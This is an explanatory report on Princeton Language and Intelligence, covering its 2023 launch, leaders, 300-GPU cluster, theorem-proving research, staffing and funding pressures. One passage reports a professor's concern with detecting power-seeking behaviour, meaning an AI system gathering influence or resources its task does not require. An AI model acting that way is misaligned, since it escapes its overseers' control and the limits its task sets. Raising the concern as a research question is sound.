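# The founding of Princeton Language and Intelligence and its place in Princeton's AI strategy

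## How Princeton set up and announced the initiative

Princeton University launched Princeton Language and Intelligence (PLI), a research initiative on large AI models, on 26 September 2023, with the computer scientist Sanjeev Arora as its first director. Its members study how large models work and affect society, and help scholars in other fields use them. By 2023 a few companies were building nearly all of the most capable models, and Princeton wanted its own researchers to stay involved in the work.

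### Language models and the companies that build them

A large language model is an AI system that learns from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. In early 2023, Bernstein explained in the *Princeton Alumni Weekly* that such a model picks up patterns from a wide range of human writing, including which words tend to follow which, how tenses work, and how people put an argument together. Given the opening of a sentence, the model guesses the next word, adds it, and guesses again. A model trained on enough text produces fluent prose this way.

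Developers train such a model in stages. The first, pre-training, costs the most. The model learns from a huge body of general text, using large numbers of GPUs, chips that carry out many calculations at once. In post-training, which is much cheaper, developers teach the model to follow instructions and answer in ways people prefer. OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, did this with thousands of staged conversations in which human trainers steered the program towards suitable replies.

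OpenAI released ChatGPT for free on its website in late November 2022, and it drew a million visitors within five days. GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, had taken two years to reach a million subscribers. The tutorial *Language Models* (2023) noted that language models had existed for several years, mostly of interest to specialists, and that some people were surprised by how quickly they entered popular culture.

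Princeton's faculty began trying out ChatGPT. Arvind Narayanan, a professor of computer science, gave it questions from his information security final exam and had to read some of the answers three times before he was sure they were nonsense. Arora asked it for a news item about Tom Cruise visiting Baker Rink, the campus ice rink, and it wrote one with invented quotations. He told Bernstein that OpenAI had designed it to produce plausible text, which need not be accurate. On 25 January 2023, two deans wrote to the teaching faculty, declining to ban such tools and letting instructors set the rules for their own classes.

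Language researchers had long divided their field into steps, such as extracting facts from a document or keeping a run of sentences coherent, and a doctoral student could spend years on one of them. A single large model now did the whole job, and very few academics could build one. In a lecture described in *Training Language Models* (Lobjanidze, 2024), Danqi Chen, a Princeton computer scientist, asked where academic researchers stand when only a handful of companies can afford the training. Microsoft had announced an investment in OpenAI in January 2023 that *The New York Times* put at $10 billion.

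Secrecy was a barrier for academics, as was cost. Researchers call a model open if its developer publishes the trained parameters, the numbers that determine the model's output, and fully open if it also publishes the training data and code. In Princeton University's *AI at Princeton*, from early 2024, Arora described two extremes: proprietary models "about which we do not know any details", and fully open ones "about which we know all the details, but frankly they aren't very good". Academics could question a strong model through its developer's website but could not examine its internal workings.

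### From first plans to public launch

Arora and the provost, Jennifer Rexford, told The Daily Princetonian, the student newspaper, in October 2023 that the initiative took about a year from inception to formal launch. The sudden popularity of chatbots sped up the process. A year before the launch was September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out, so the idea may well predate ChatGPT, but "about a year" is too imprecise to be sure.

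In March 2023 Arora gave a presentation to the Board of Trustees. Rexford told the newspaper that this and other presentations at the meeting were meant to show the trustees how the faculty were thinking about AI, and to suggest that Princeton should approach the field differently "because it moves so quickly" and because "we have to position ourselves relative to industry". The newspaper gave no date for the board's approval.

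Rexford became provost, the university's chief academic officer, that same month. She had previously chaired the computer science department and, in that role, spoken up for its work on language. Gasparini's *Artificial intelligence enters a new era* quoted her as saying that the two main things a computer must learn in order to gain knowledge are to see and to read. Arora and Meredith Martin, an associate professor of English who directs the university's Center for Digital Humanities, were not trustees, but both suggested that Rexford had probably played a pivotal part in winning the board's approval.

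Her views also help explain why Princeton chose an initiative over a new department. In *AI at Princeton* she argued that any fixed framing of AI research would soon be out of date, and that the university should start intensive projects led by groups of faculty from several disciplines, free of the procedures that usually slow universities down. PLI was one such project. The university would pay at first, and Rexford expected outside funders to take over later.

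Princeton presented PLI to the public on the afternoon of Tuesday 26 September 2023, in the lecture hall McCosh 50. *AI@Princeton*, the notice for the event, advertised three hours of short talks by more than a dozen faculty members on three themes: how large AI models work, how they affect society, and how researchers use them across the disciplines. Only holders of a university ID could attend in person, but anyone could watch the live stream. The speakers' fields included computer science, psychology and classics. Rexford said that progress over the past year or so had "surprised even the experts in the field", and Arora announced that PLI would soon have a computing budget of $10 million.

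The written announcement followed in October. Princeton Engineering's page *Sanjeev Arora* lists it among the news about him, under a headline that begins "Beyond ChatGPT". The rest of that headline is the title of Fuller-Wright's university article, *Princeton Language and Intelligence initiative pushes the boundaries of large AI models*. Fuller-Wright describes PLI as "announced in October 2023" and then quotes what Rexford said at the kickoff symposium on 26 September.

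Later writers dated the launch from one event or the other. In April 2024 The Daily Princetonian (2024) wrote that the university had launched PLI in October, while the university's own *AI at Princeton* gave September. September is the better launch date because, by the afternoon of that month's event, PLI had a director, a public programme and the promise of a budget.

### The three aims, and what they promised on safety

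PLI stated its aims on its website, and The Daily Princetonian reproduced them that October. The initiative would seek a fundamental understanding of large AI models, make them usable in research and education across disciplines, and study AI's social and ethical implications while developing methods "to avert any harms". PLI's job advertisements in *Princeton University, Language and Intelligence* include the same statement and add a commitment to keep AI expertise "in the public sphere". According to that page, PLI's member faculty come from more than a dozen departments in the sciences, humanities, social sciences and engineering.

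Arora gave the newspaper a hypothetical example of the work across disciplines, in which a scholar has a fair amount of text to sort into categories and the sorting takes "some smarts" beyond a text search. He thought doing this through ChatGPT would probably cost more than doing it on Princeton's own machines. Some scholars would also have proprietary data that they might not be free to send to OpenAI, and processing it on campus could be legally easier, "although this needs looking into". PLI might also develop its own language models for particular fields of study.

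The launch documents covered safety only briefly. The website statement does not use the word. It commits PLI to developing methods against harm, which implies technical work, but does not specify which harms or what kind of methods. Fuller-Wright writes that the initiative will "examine AI's safety, policy and ethical implications". This is a weaker commitment than developing methods, and someone who read only the article would expect studies of risk but no particular safeguards. Princeton University's current profile of the initiative, *Princeton Language and Intelligence (PLI)*, keeps the article's wording almost unchanged.

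Arora's research interests connect safety to the study of how models work. On his department page, Princeton University's *Sanjeev Arora*, he describes his interest as developing mathematical and conceptual understanding "to enable better and safer AI". In *AI at Princeton*, Elad Hazan, another Princeton professor of computer science, asked more specifically how to prevent language models from helping bad actors or spreading disinformation, and how to detect power-seeking behaviour, meaning attempts by an AI system to gain influence or resources that its task does not require. The university presented these as Hazan's concerns and did not assign them to PLI.

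### The case for research that companies neglect

Rexford told The Daily Princetonian that a university had reason to enter a field in which companies could outspend it, because companies have little incentive to invest heavily in certain questions. She said a major part of PLI's mission was to study those questions, such as research projects in the humanities and how people should evaluate and govern large language models. By April 2024, PLI had awarded money to 14 projects, on subjects ranging from wildlife conservation to African languages.

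Her argument is most persuasive on evaluation and governance, because a company benefits from grading its own model highly and will have to follow the AI rules it advises on. Arora made a related point in *AI at Princeton*, calling universities "disinterested parties" who can help society and government understand AI. Narayanan, who directs Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, went further. He said that most of computer science focuses on questions that help industry, and he wanted a part of the discipline "whose purpose is to hold power to account".

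"Disinterested" needs some qualification at Princeton, where Hazan was a professor while also leading Google DeepMind's laboratory in the town. Rexford's case is also less clear for designing smaller and cheaper models, another topic she put forward in 2024. Companies save money when models shrink, so they have good reason to do this work themselves. She feared that a few companies would keep the technology "locked up", but that argument is about who may use the results, and it holds only if the university publishes its methods.

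Martin, who works in the humanities, welcomed the initiative. She told the newspaper that with such resources in such a small place, people could do things faster than elsewhere. She said the result would be "for the good", provided PLI attracted and kept faculty who work on AI in diverse ways, "not just full steam ahead, but maybe rethinking evaluative frameworks". Her hope is among the easiest to check of those voiced at the launch, because it depends on whom the university recruits and who stays.

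Without waiting for the outcome, her own centre announced a series of public conversations, the Princeton LLM Forum, on 8 October 2023, twelve days after the launch. It organised the series with the computer science department, with support from the university's Humanities Council. The Princeton Center for Digital Humanities' *Introducing the LLM Forum Series* (2023) describes the conversations as being about what language models imply for our understanding of language, society, culture and theory of mind (the capacity to attribute thoughts to others).

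### Arora, Narasimhan and Chen

Arora made his name in the theory of computation, the study of which problems computers can solve and with what resources. He took his doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1994 with a thesis on probabilistically checkable proofs. These proofs use a format that lets a checker tell, with high probability, whether the whole proof is sound by reading only a few randomly chosen places. The theorem Arora helped to prove about them implies that, for many problems of finding the best solution, even getting close to the best is as hard as finding it exactly. He won the Gödel Prize, a leading award in theoretical computer science, in 2001 and again in 2010.

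Arora later turned to the mathematics of deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, which is the method behind language models. Engineers found by trial that these networks work, and theorists are still trying to explain why. By early 2024 the university credited Arora with leading efforts to explain the mathematics behind large language models. That made him a natural choice to lead an initiative whose first aim was to understand these models, though he had not built a well-known one himself.

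Princeton described Karthik Narasimhan, one of its computer scientists, as a co-inventor of GPT, the line of OpenAI models that led to ChatGPT. He and three other researchers wrote OpenAI's 2018 paper on the first GPT, a model they pre-trained on general text and then adjusted to particular tasks. Princeton counted him among the people whose work PLI draws on, but did not give him an official post in it.

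Chen, who became PLI's associate director, works on natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. She received her doctorate from Stanford in 2018 and was a visiting scientist at Facebook AI Research before she came to Princeton, according to her department profile, Princeton University's *Danqi Chen*. She co-leads Princeton's language-processing group. She helped develop RoBERTa, a model that researchers at Facebook and the University of Washington released in 2019. Its developers largely kept the design of Google's BERT model but trained it for longer on much more text. RoBERTa scored considerably higher than BERT, which showed how much a model's performance depended on pre-training, the stage that universities could least afford.

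It is less certain when Chen became associate director. The Daily Princetonian named Arora as director in October 2023 but mentioned no associate director, and in early 2024 the university cited Chen for RoBERTa without giving her a title at PLI. Data Center Dynamics' *Princeton University acquires 300 strong Nvidia H100 GPU cluster* calls her associate director and quotes her hope that academics will "chart their own course in AI". That report is undated, but Princeton had described the hardware by spring 2024. The earliest firmly dated document that gives her the title is *Office Hours*, a listing for the May 2024 meeting of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference. She may have held the position from the start, but the title is on record only from that spring. Her own page, *Danqi Chen*, now describes her as "an associate director"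 and lists a year away from the university, in 2025–26, on the technical staff of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab.

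## What Princeton's computers allow its researchers to do

### From a $10 million budget to 300 GPUs

The $10 million computing budget that Arora announced at the launch appears to have gone almost entirely on one GPU cluster, a group of machines wired together so that they can share a job. In November 2023 Princeton University advertised for PLI's first research fellows, promising access to a "$9.6M GPU cluster (300 H100s)" (*Princeton Language and Intelligence Postdoctoral Research Fellowship*, 2023). The H100 was then Nvidia's best chip for training large models. That is $32,000 per GPU, presumably including the machines and network around the chips.

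The money for the cluster came mainly from the endowment, according to Data Center Dynamics, but having it did not guarantee that Princeton could get the chips. Arora told The Daily Princetonian in October 2023 that customers had already bought all the GPUs, including H100s, that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC would make over the next year. The November advertisement described the cluster in the present tense, but the fellows would not arrive until September 2024. In December, Fuller-Wright wrote that PLI "will enable the purchase" of a cluster. By early spring 2024, Princeton University was showing photographs of the new machines in its data centre.

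The cluster does not seem to have grown since. Lobjanidze, reporting on Chen's December 2024 lecture, puts Princeton's investment at "300 and 200 GPUs". Someone probably misheard "300 H100 GPUs", since the same article has "practice learning" where Chen almost certainly said "preference learning", though the figure could mean that the university had bought 200 more. A year later, Princeton University's *AI Postdoctoral Research Fellows*, which asked for applications by 31 December 2025, still advertised 300 H100s. It described them as the cluster of the AI Lab, which by then housed PLI. Princeton University's *Applications open for AI Postdoctoral Research Fellows* (2026), a notice from May 2026, mentions the cluster but gives no number, so the latest firm count is 300, from late 2025.

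Princeton has other GPUs, but fewer of them suit this work than the totals suggest. Princeton University's *Computing facilities*, last updated in June 2024, lists 668 GPUs on Della, the largest shared cluster on campus, and 720 on ionic, which belongs to the computer science department. An undated user guide, *The Della cluster and the PLI partition*, says that PLI has its own section of Della and that researchers apply by form for time on it. The 668 therefore probably include some or all of the H100s.

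Ionic is a poor substitute because its network is slow. When many machines train one model, they have to exchange results constantly, and each ionic machine has a single link of 10 gigabits per second. Each machine in Empire AI, a cluster shared by research institutions in New York State, has eight links of 400 gigabits per second for this traffic, according to Columbia University's *Empire AI*.

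### What 300 GPUs can train

The computation needed to train a model depends mainly on how many parameters it has and how many tokens, or pieces of text, it learns from. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, with two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. An H100 can do nearly 10^15 operations a second at the precision usual for training. In practice the chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another, so 40% of peak speed is a reasonable assumption. At that rate, 300 H100s do about 1.2 × 10^17 operations a second.

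What follows is a rough estimate from those figures, not a measurement made at Princeton. Training a 3-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens takes

6 × (3 × 10^9) × 10^12 = 1.8 × 10^22 operations,

which the cluster would finish in about 42 hours. Meta's Llama 3.1, an open model with 405 billion parameters released in 2024, took 3.8 × 10^25 operations, some 2,000 times as many. Princeton's cluster would have needed about ten years.

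Most academics could not complete even the smaller run in a reasonable time. *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (Klyman, Bao and colleagues, 2024) found that academics who have any GPUs typically have between one and eight. Training the 3-billion-parameter model on eight H100s would take 66 days. Princeton's cluster would take about two days, so researchers can train the same model repeatedly, changing one thing each time. Training ten versions, each on a different mixture of text, would take the cluster about two and a half weeks.

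Nobody else could use the cluster during those weeks, however. Elise Porter, executive director of Harvard's Kempner Institute, says in *Massive Increase of Computing Power for Kempner Institute at Harvard* (John, 2026) that at most universities, one large project would halt all other work for months. A Princeton researcher who wants the whole cluster competes with every colleague who wants part of it, even those who want only eight GPUs for an afternoon.

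### Princeton's cluster beside others

PLI's 2023 advertisement called the cluster one of the largest for machine learning in academia, which was fair at the time. Harvard had announced 384 H100s that year, and the University of Texas at Austin followed with 600 in 2024. Companies were buying far more. Klyman and colleagues note that Meta announced plans for 350,000 H100s in the same week that Princeton announced its 300. By the estimate above, Meta's chips would have trained Llama 3.1 in a little over three days, if so many could work together equally well. In 2023, Google spent almost $200 million on computing for a single model, Gemini Ultra, about twenty times what Princeton paid for its cluster.

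Other universities have since expanded their computing. Harvard's Kempner Institute, which studies natural and artificial intelligence, planned to finish its expansion in spring 2026. *MIT ORCD to bolster computing cluster with over 200 NVIDIA B200 GPUs* (2026), a February article in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech, reports a purchase that followed a $31 million matching grant from the state. NCSA, the supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois, runs the DeltaAI cluster, described in its *DeltaAI Hardware and Network*.

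| Cluster | GPUs | Date of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Princeton | 300 H100s | Late 2025 | Princeton University |
| Harvard, Kempner Institute | 1,144, including 424 H200s and 384 H100s | Spring 2026, planned | John |
| MIT | Over 200 B200s, plus hundreds of older GPUs | February 2026, planned | The Tech |
| Texas at Austin | 600 H100s | 2024, announced | Klyman and colleagues |
| DeltaAI, Illinois | 608 H100s | Undated | NCSA |
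| Empire AI, New York | 144 H100s and 48 H200s | Autumn 2025 | Columbia University |

Princeton has fallen on this list because other institutions have added computing power and it has not. Harvard has nearly four times as many GPUs, and one project there can use almost 400 H200s, a version of the H100 with more memory, without interrupting other researchers' work. MIT has fewer new chips than Princeton's 300 H100s, but they are B200s, which each do more than twice the work of an H100, so together they should be faster. Empire AI was due to add a second system by the end of May 2026, and Columbia University expects a third to be fully running in the first half of 2028.

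The totals overstate how much computing the shared machines offer each researcher. Several institutions share Empire AI, and 132 of DeltaAI's 152 nodes serve federal research programmes. Princeton's cluster serves one fairly small university, so a researcher there may get more time on it than someone elsewhere gets on a bigger one. This does not make up for the gap with companies, whose planned purchases of 2024 were already a thousand times Princeton's. By November 2026, AI investment had passed $1 trillion, according to the research institute Stanford HAI.

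### Chen's case for academic research

In her 2024 lecture, Chen said the cluster was "in no way comparable to the industry scale" but allowed Princeton's researchers to "engage meaningfully" in training. She wanted academics to evaluate large models, train small ones, and work on post-training.

Evaluation needs the least computing. Researchers design a test of what a model can and cannot do, then run it on a company's model through the developer's online service or on a copy of an open model. They test the large model itself, so their results are not limited to small models. Studies of closed models depend on the developer's cooperation, because the company can change or withdraw a model partway through.

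Chen recommended training models with two to three billion parameters, about the size in the 42-hour estimate. She was particularly interested in pre-training data. Developers mix text from web crawls, books, computer code, Wikipedia and other sources, but nobody has a reliable way to measure its quality or decide how much of each source to include. She said most existing methods for choosing data either apply hand-written rules or look for text that resembles a trusted source such as Wikipedia. A group that can train a small model in two days can compare mixtures directly.

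The best mixture for a small model may not be the best for a large one. A large model can learn from rare or difficult material that a small one cannot, and some abilities barely show in small models. Researchers can partly test for this by training models of several sizes and checking whether a mixture's advantage persists as the models grow. Testing two mixtures at 1, 3 and 30 billion parameters, training each model on a trillion tokens, would occupy Princeton's whole cluster for about 40 days. That is feasible perhaps once or twice a year, and the largest model would still be less than a tenth the size of Llama 3.1. For larger models, Princeton's researchers have to extrapolate or hope that a company tries the idea and publishes the result.

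Chen also argued for training models on the grounds that researchers come up with better ways to improve them only if they take part in the training. The objection applies less to this reason, because the experience is useful to a student even if a particular finding fails at a larger scale.

Post-training costs less than pre-training because researchers start with a model that someone else has already trained, but they depend on others to publish such models.

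### Goedel-Prover-V2

PLI's work on automated theorem proving is a good test of what post-training can achieve. In *Goedel-Prover-V2*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained two models to write mathematical proofs in Lean, a programming language whose compiler checks every step. Nine of the paper's 20 authors, including Arora and Chen, list PLI as an affiliation. The others come from Nvidia, Amazon, Meta, Stanford and three Chinese universities.

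The team started from two open models by the Chinese company Alibaba, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, with 8 and 32 billion parameters. They had existing provers from another Chinese company, DeepSeek, attempt a large set of problems, kept the proofs that Lean accepted, and trained the Qwen models on them. They then taught the models to fix their own mistakes. When Lean rejects a proof, the model receives the compiler's error messages and revises the proof, up to twice in the main tests. Scores fell significantly when the researchers withheld the error messages, so the improvement did not come only from the extra attempts.

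A prover learns little from problems that are far too easy or too hard, so the team generated new ones near the limit of its ability. They turned unproved intermediate steps from failed proofs into separate problems. Since a step might be false, they added its negation as well. They also had Qwen3-32B write easier variants of problems the prover had failed and harder variants of those it had solved. Another model they had trained translated these variants into Lean. In a test, it successfully translated 228 of 300 competition problems, compared with 161 for an earlier translator, Kimina-Autoformalizer.

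The last stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model tries problems and training strengthens whatever produced a correct proof. The team used only problems that the model solved sometimes, but no more than three-quarters of the time. Late in training they noticed a side effect. Single attempts were succeeding more often, but the attempts had become so alike that a batch of 32 solved fewer problems between them. The remedy was to average the parameters before and after training:

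(1 − α)θ₀ + αθ,

where θ₀ stands for the original parameters, θ for the trained ones, and α for a number between 0 and 1 that sets the balance. The averaged model produced more varied attempts.

The researchers tested the provers on MiniF2F, whose test set has 244 problems at the level of high-school competitions, and PutnamBench, which has 644 problems from an undergraduate competition. A problem counts as solved if at least one of 32 attempts succeeds.

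| Prover | MiniF2F | PutnamBench |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, 671 billion parameters | 82.4% | 22 solved |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, 8 billion | 84.6% | not listed |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, 32 billion | 88.1% | 43 solved |
| The same, with self-correction | 90.4% | 57 solved |

The last row is slightly generous because each attempt with self-correction can include two revisions. But the 32-billion-parameter model beats DeepSeek's even without self-correction, and so does a model one-eightieth of DeepSeek's size on MiniF2F. The larger Goedel model solved 86 PutnamBench problems with 184 attempts per problem, while DeepSeek's had solved 47 with 1,024. That result put the Goedel model first among open provers in the summer of 2025.

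Lin and colleagues conclude that researchers can advance the field without extremely large models or vast computing resources. This is true of running the finished prover but much less true of making it. DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model supplied many of the training examples, and the team used 144 H100s, equal to nearly half of Princeton's cluster, to generate its corrections. They ran that step with Nvidia's software, and the chips may have belonged to Nvidia. Anthropic's closed model Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the first 50,000 examples for the translator.

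Other systems soon overtook Goedel-Prover-V2. Seed-Prover, a closed system that the Chinese company ByteDance developed at about the same time, solved 331 PutnamBench problems, nearly four times as many, though probably with far more computing. By December 2025, *Gödel's Poetry* (2025) referred to Goedel-Prover-V2's lead among open models in the past tense. That project also used the Princeton-led prover to try each theorem directly, and broke the theorem into smaller parts if the prover failed. This was possible because the team had published the models, along with the code and data.

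### Arora's case for open models

In early 2024 Arora saw an opportunity for Princeton because AI models were either secret or open but weak. "It is here in the open space that Princeton will lead," he said. He expected Princeton's open models to support research at American universities and earn public trust.

Companies have since filled much of that opening. Alibaba and DeepSeek publish the parameters of strong models, and anyone with enough GPUs can examine or retrain them, as the Goedel team did. But these companies generally keep their training data private. Without it, researchers cannot trace a model's behaviour to the text it learned from, or be sure that the text did not include the questions in a test. Arora's argument now holds only for fully open models. Goedel-Prover-V2 is only partly open, because the team published the data for its own training but started from a Qwen model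 whose pre-training data remains private.

Universities also have no say in whether companies keep publishing. In *Universities Must Reclaim AI Research for the Public Good* (2025), the directors of Stanford HAI warned that companies were becoming more secretive. Google DeepMind had begun delaying some papers by six months, and Meta had announced deep cuts to its fundamental research unit. The directors urged universities to invest in open models and to pool their computing, data and staff. Their institute would benefit from such spending, and they left out Alibaba and DeepSeek, which were releasing strong open models that year. But they were right that one university can hardly build such models alone. Alibaba trained the Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens. By the same rough estimate as before, pre-training Qwen3-32B would take all of Princeton's 300 H100s nearly two years.

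## How the initiative is staffed and funded

Princeton paid for the GPU cluster once, but it has to pay the people who use it every year. PLI offered its first research fellows $110,000 each in salary and research money. At that rate, the $9.6 million spent on the cluster would have funded about 87 fellows for a year. Fuller-Wright wrote in December 2023 that PLI would also fund research scientists and engineers "at all levels". Professors who join keep their posts in their departments; Chen, for example, is both an associate professor of computer science and an associate director of PLI.

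### Fellows, scientists and engineers

PLI was hiring before its public launch. Princeton University advertised for research scientists for the "newly created" initiative and asked for applications by 7 August 2023, seven weeks before the launch event in McCosh 50, so it had probably approved money for PLI by that summer. Applicants needed a doctorate and a good publication record. Those hired would serve three-year terms and could teach part-time. The Center for Statistics and Machine Learning, which predated PLI, handled the appointments.

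The fellowships are for recent PhD graduates. In November 2023 Princeton offered fellows $100,000 a year, another $10,000 for research, time on the cluster, and a one-year appointment that PLI could renew for a second year. This was generous for a postdoc, since the US National Institutes of Health's stipends for new postdocs then started below $60,000, but AI companies pay far more for the same skills. Two years later the salary was still $100,000, which was worth less after inflation. By then Princeton had also made renewal depend on "continued funding", a condition missing from the 2023 advertisement. This may be routine wording, because the university attached a similar condition to an engineering post.

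That post was to lead PLI's software engineers. According to Princeton University's *Lead Research Software Engineer* (2025), the team maintains the shared code for training and prompting large models, helps scholars in other disciplines use it, and can co-author papers. Engineers on three-year terms can keep practical knowledge in the group when a fellow leaves after a year. The vacancy has a reference number from 2024 but was posted in August 2025, so Princeton may have had trouble filling the job, or someone may have left it. Princeton University's *Research Software Engineer II* (2026) advertised a job for an engineer serving the whole AI Lab.

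| Post | Date of advertisement | Term | Salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research scientist, PLI | Summer 2023 | 3 years | Not given |
| Research fellow, PLI | November 2023 | 1 year, renewable for a second | $100,000 |
| Lead software engineer, PLI | August 2025 | 3 years, renewable | $160,000–177,000 |
| Research fellow, PLI | Late 2025 | 1 year, renewable | $100,000 |
| Software engineer, AI Lab | May 2026 | Up to 3 years, renewable | $125,000–140,000 |

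Princeton has also had to limit the visas it offers. For a set of AI Lab fellowships on AI and culture, Princeton University's *Princeton Laboratory for Artificial Intelligence Postdoctoral Research Fellows* (2026) ruled out H-1B work visas for anyone who would have to collect one at a consulate abroad, though other visas remained possible. The restriction was probably a response to the $100,000 fee that the federal government introduced for many such H-1B visas in September 2025, which would have doubled the cost of a fellow's first year.

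### Safety among the subjects PLI recruits for

PLI wants fellows who design, study or build large models, and its projects cover language, images, computer code and scientific data. In 2023 Princeton University said PLI was "also interested in AI safety, fairness, and alignment", where alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its designers intend. In the late-2025 advertisement, the university strengthened "interested in" to "focused on", but it did not reserve any fellowships for these subjects, so a year's intake could include nobody who works on them.

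When Princeton University described the lead engineer's job, it placed safety in the same research theme as the design, evaluation and understanding of large models. Some of PLI's work fits that description. In *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, Zhao, Kaur and colleagues studied whether models can combine skills in ways they did not see in training, using a test that requires a short paragraph showing several given language skills at once. Models they trained on examples combining two or three skills also became better at combining four or five.

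The researchers note that this kind of generalisation matters to safety and alignment. A developer can test a model on single skills and some pairs, but the number of combinations grows too quickly to test them all. If models can combine skills unaided, a model that passes every test may still be able to do something harmful that nobody tested for. The paper helps explain this risk but does not provide a safeguard.

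### Chen's year in industry and where her researchers went

Chen spent a year at Thinking Machines Lab in 2025–26, and had previously worked at Google DeepMind and Facebook. She still lists herself as an associate director of PLI.

Many of the people Chen trained have also gone to companies. *Lab*, her research group's page, listed six former PLI postdocs as of September 2026. Two are now assistant professors at other universities, and four work for companies. Four of the six stayed only about a year. All six students who finished doctorates with her between 2024 and 2026 also work for companies, though two have faculty posts waiting. One current doctoral student is on leave at Anthropic.

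Most of the younger people, by contrast, went on to further study. Of the 22 former undergraduates and master's students on the same page, some of whom left before PLI existed, 14 went on to doctoral programmes, two started master's degrees and six joined companies. Companies therefore mostly recruit people in this group after a university has paid for their training.

Chen's group does not represent PLI as a whole. Its researchers build language models, a skill companies want to hire for. A historian or psychologist who works with PLI probably gets fewer job offers from companies.

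These departures look like a loss given PLI's commitment to keep AI expertise "in the public sphere". Researchers who join a company usually cannot publish what they learn about its data or training methods. While Chen was away, PLI also had less time from one of its most experienced model builders, and students had less access to her.

But PLI appoints fellows for only a year or two, so they were always going to leave. Two of the six took what they had learned to other universities, where they can teach it to their own students. People also come back from companies. Chen's year at a company gave her a chance to get the hands-on experience of training models that she recommends to academics, with more computing than Princeton has. She will have to keep the company's secrets, but she can still use what she learned about which problems matter and how to run a large training project.

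Describing these moves as an exchange is convincing for Chen and for the two graduates with upcoming faculty posts, provided they take them up. It is less convincing for the four postdocs in companies, none of whom has announced a return on the group's page. PLI could settle the matter by publishing where all its fellows go and how many later return to universities.

### From endowment money to outside funders

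PLI's first money came from the university, much of it from the endowment. Rexford told The Daily Princetonian in 2023 that a project at such an early stage struggles to win government grants. The university would therefore get "a flywheel going" by paying for early results that would attract federal agencies and foundations. She did not think such projects would need central support indefinitely, and said that if they did, "that would be a failure". She did not say when the shift to outside funding should happen or how much of the cost it should cover.

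Princeton has published no separate accounts for PLI or the AI Lab, so nobody outside the university can tell how far the plan has progressed. Most of the publicly disclosed awards went to individual researchers. Chen thanks the National Science Foundation (NSF), the Sloan Foundation and nine companies, among others, for supporting her group, but she gives no amounts or dates, and some of that support may predate PLI.

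Outside funders also support researchers who use PLI's computers. *Large language models and the entropy of English*, a 2025 paper by physicists, acknowledges an NSF graduate fellowship and the Simons Foundation. The work was run on PLI's machines and a cluster at Texas A&M University. The acknowledgement does not show that any of the grant money went to PLI.

The University of Michigan's *$3 million DARPA funding for research on emergent capabilities in language models* (2025) describes a more promising award from DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. Wei Hu of Michigan will use the money to study the mathematics of how models combine skills, with collaborators at Princeton and the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago. Arora's group at PLI works on the same question and may well be the Princeton partner, but the announcement does not mention PLI or give Princeton's share.

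Grants of this kind pay for projects. PLI's continuing costs are for fellows, engineers and, before long, replacements for GPUs bought in 2023. Rexford's standard applies mainly to these costs, which no outside funder has publicly committed to covering.

### What companies pay for

Companies could cover some of those costs. The Princeton AI Lab invited industry leaders to an evening at a Morgan Stanley office in New York, where Arora and other professors gave short talks about the lab's initiatives and the hosts sought "collaboration, partnership". There is no public record of how much any company has since paid the lab or what it received in return.

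Such a deal may resemble corporate affiliate programmes elsewhere, in which a company typically pays a membership fee and gets regular contact with researchers and students. The Stanford AI Lab's *Affiliates* programme offers a small number of major companies close engagement through retreats, conferences and informal contacts. Princeton's engineering school already had an affiliates programme for NextG, its research initiative on communications networks. In Princeton Engineering (2024), the electrical engineer Yasaman Ghasempour described the partners' insights and experience as instrumental in shaping NextG's future activities. Members therefore have some say in the direction of research, even if they don't control its results.

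The university's largest public AI partnership with companies is separate from PLI. Tomlinson and Bonette (2025) reported in *In Short* that Microsoft and the cloud-computing company CoreWeave became founding partners of the NJ AI Hub, an innovation centre that Princeton launched with New Jersey's economic development authority. The hub's purpose is to build a regional AI economy, so its money should not be counted as evidence that PLI is independent of the endowment.

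### The federal cuts of 2025

Rexford planned to fund PLI from the endowment at first and from federal grants later, but both sources came under pressure in 2025. On 1 April, Princeton's president, Christopher Eisgruber, told staff that federal agencies were suspending "several dozen" research grants. *Princeton Says Federal Government Is Suspending Research Grants* (Tomlinson, 2025) named the Department of Energy, NASA and the Defense Department among the agencies. No public document lists a PLI grant among those suspended. PLI may have had few federal grants at that point, since most of its money still came from the university.

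The tax on the endowment's investment income probably matters more to PLI. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the rate would rise from 1.4% to 8% in 2026–27. Princeton had already asked units across the university to cut their budgets by 5% to 7%, and Eisgruber expected some deeper cuts over several years. The endowment and research grants together supply 83% of the university's revenue. According to WHYY's *Princeton's president says university will tighten budget because of endowment outlook*, Eisgruber attributed the budget changes to long-term trends and projections, which suggests that the university does not expect the pressure to pass quickly.

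Federal funding has continued. DARPA, part of the Defense Department, made its award to Michigan and its Princeton collaborators five months after the suspensions. In July 2026 the Department of Energy gave AI grants to projects led by four other Princeton researchers (Princeton University, *Princeton researchers awarded Genesis Mission grants from Department of Energy*, 2026). The department wants those projects to speed up work in energy, basic science and national security. PLI's research on how language models work is a less obvious fit for such a programme than fusion research, for example.

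PLI has not failed by Rexford's own standard, because three years of central support does not amount to supporting it "indefinitely". But the university now has more reason to want outside funders to take over, and federal grants have become less dependable.

### Are universities disinterested?

Arora's description of universities as "disinterested parties" is partly right. Princeton does not sell a language model, and PLI professors, unlike a company's own researchers, can count on keeping their jobs if the company's model fails a test.

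PLI's researchers do have other ties to these companies. The nine companies that Chen thanks include Google, Meta and Microsoft, and three more have supported her students. The paper by Zhao and colleagues has five authors, one of whom works at Meta. Princeton also chose Hazan, who heads Google DeepMind's Princeton laboratory, to lead a new initiative on alignment and safety, according to Princeton University's *Princeton strengthens its support for AI and data science scholarship* (2026).

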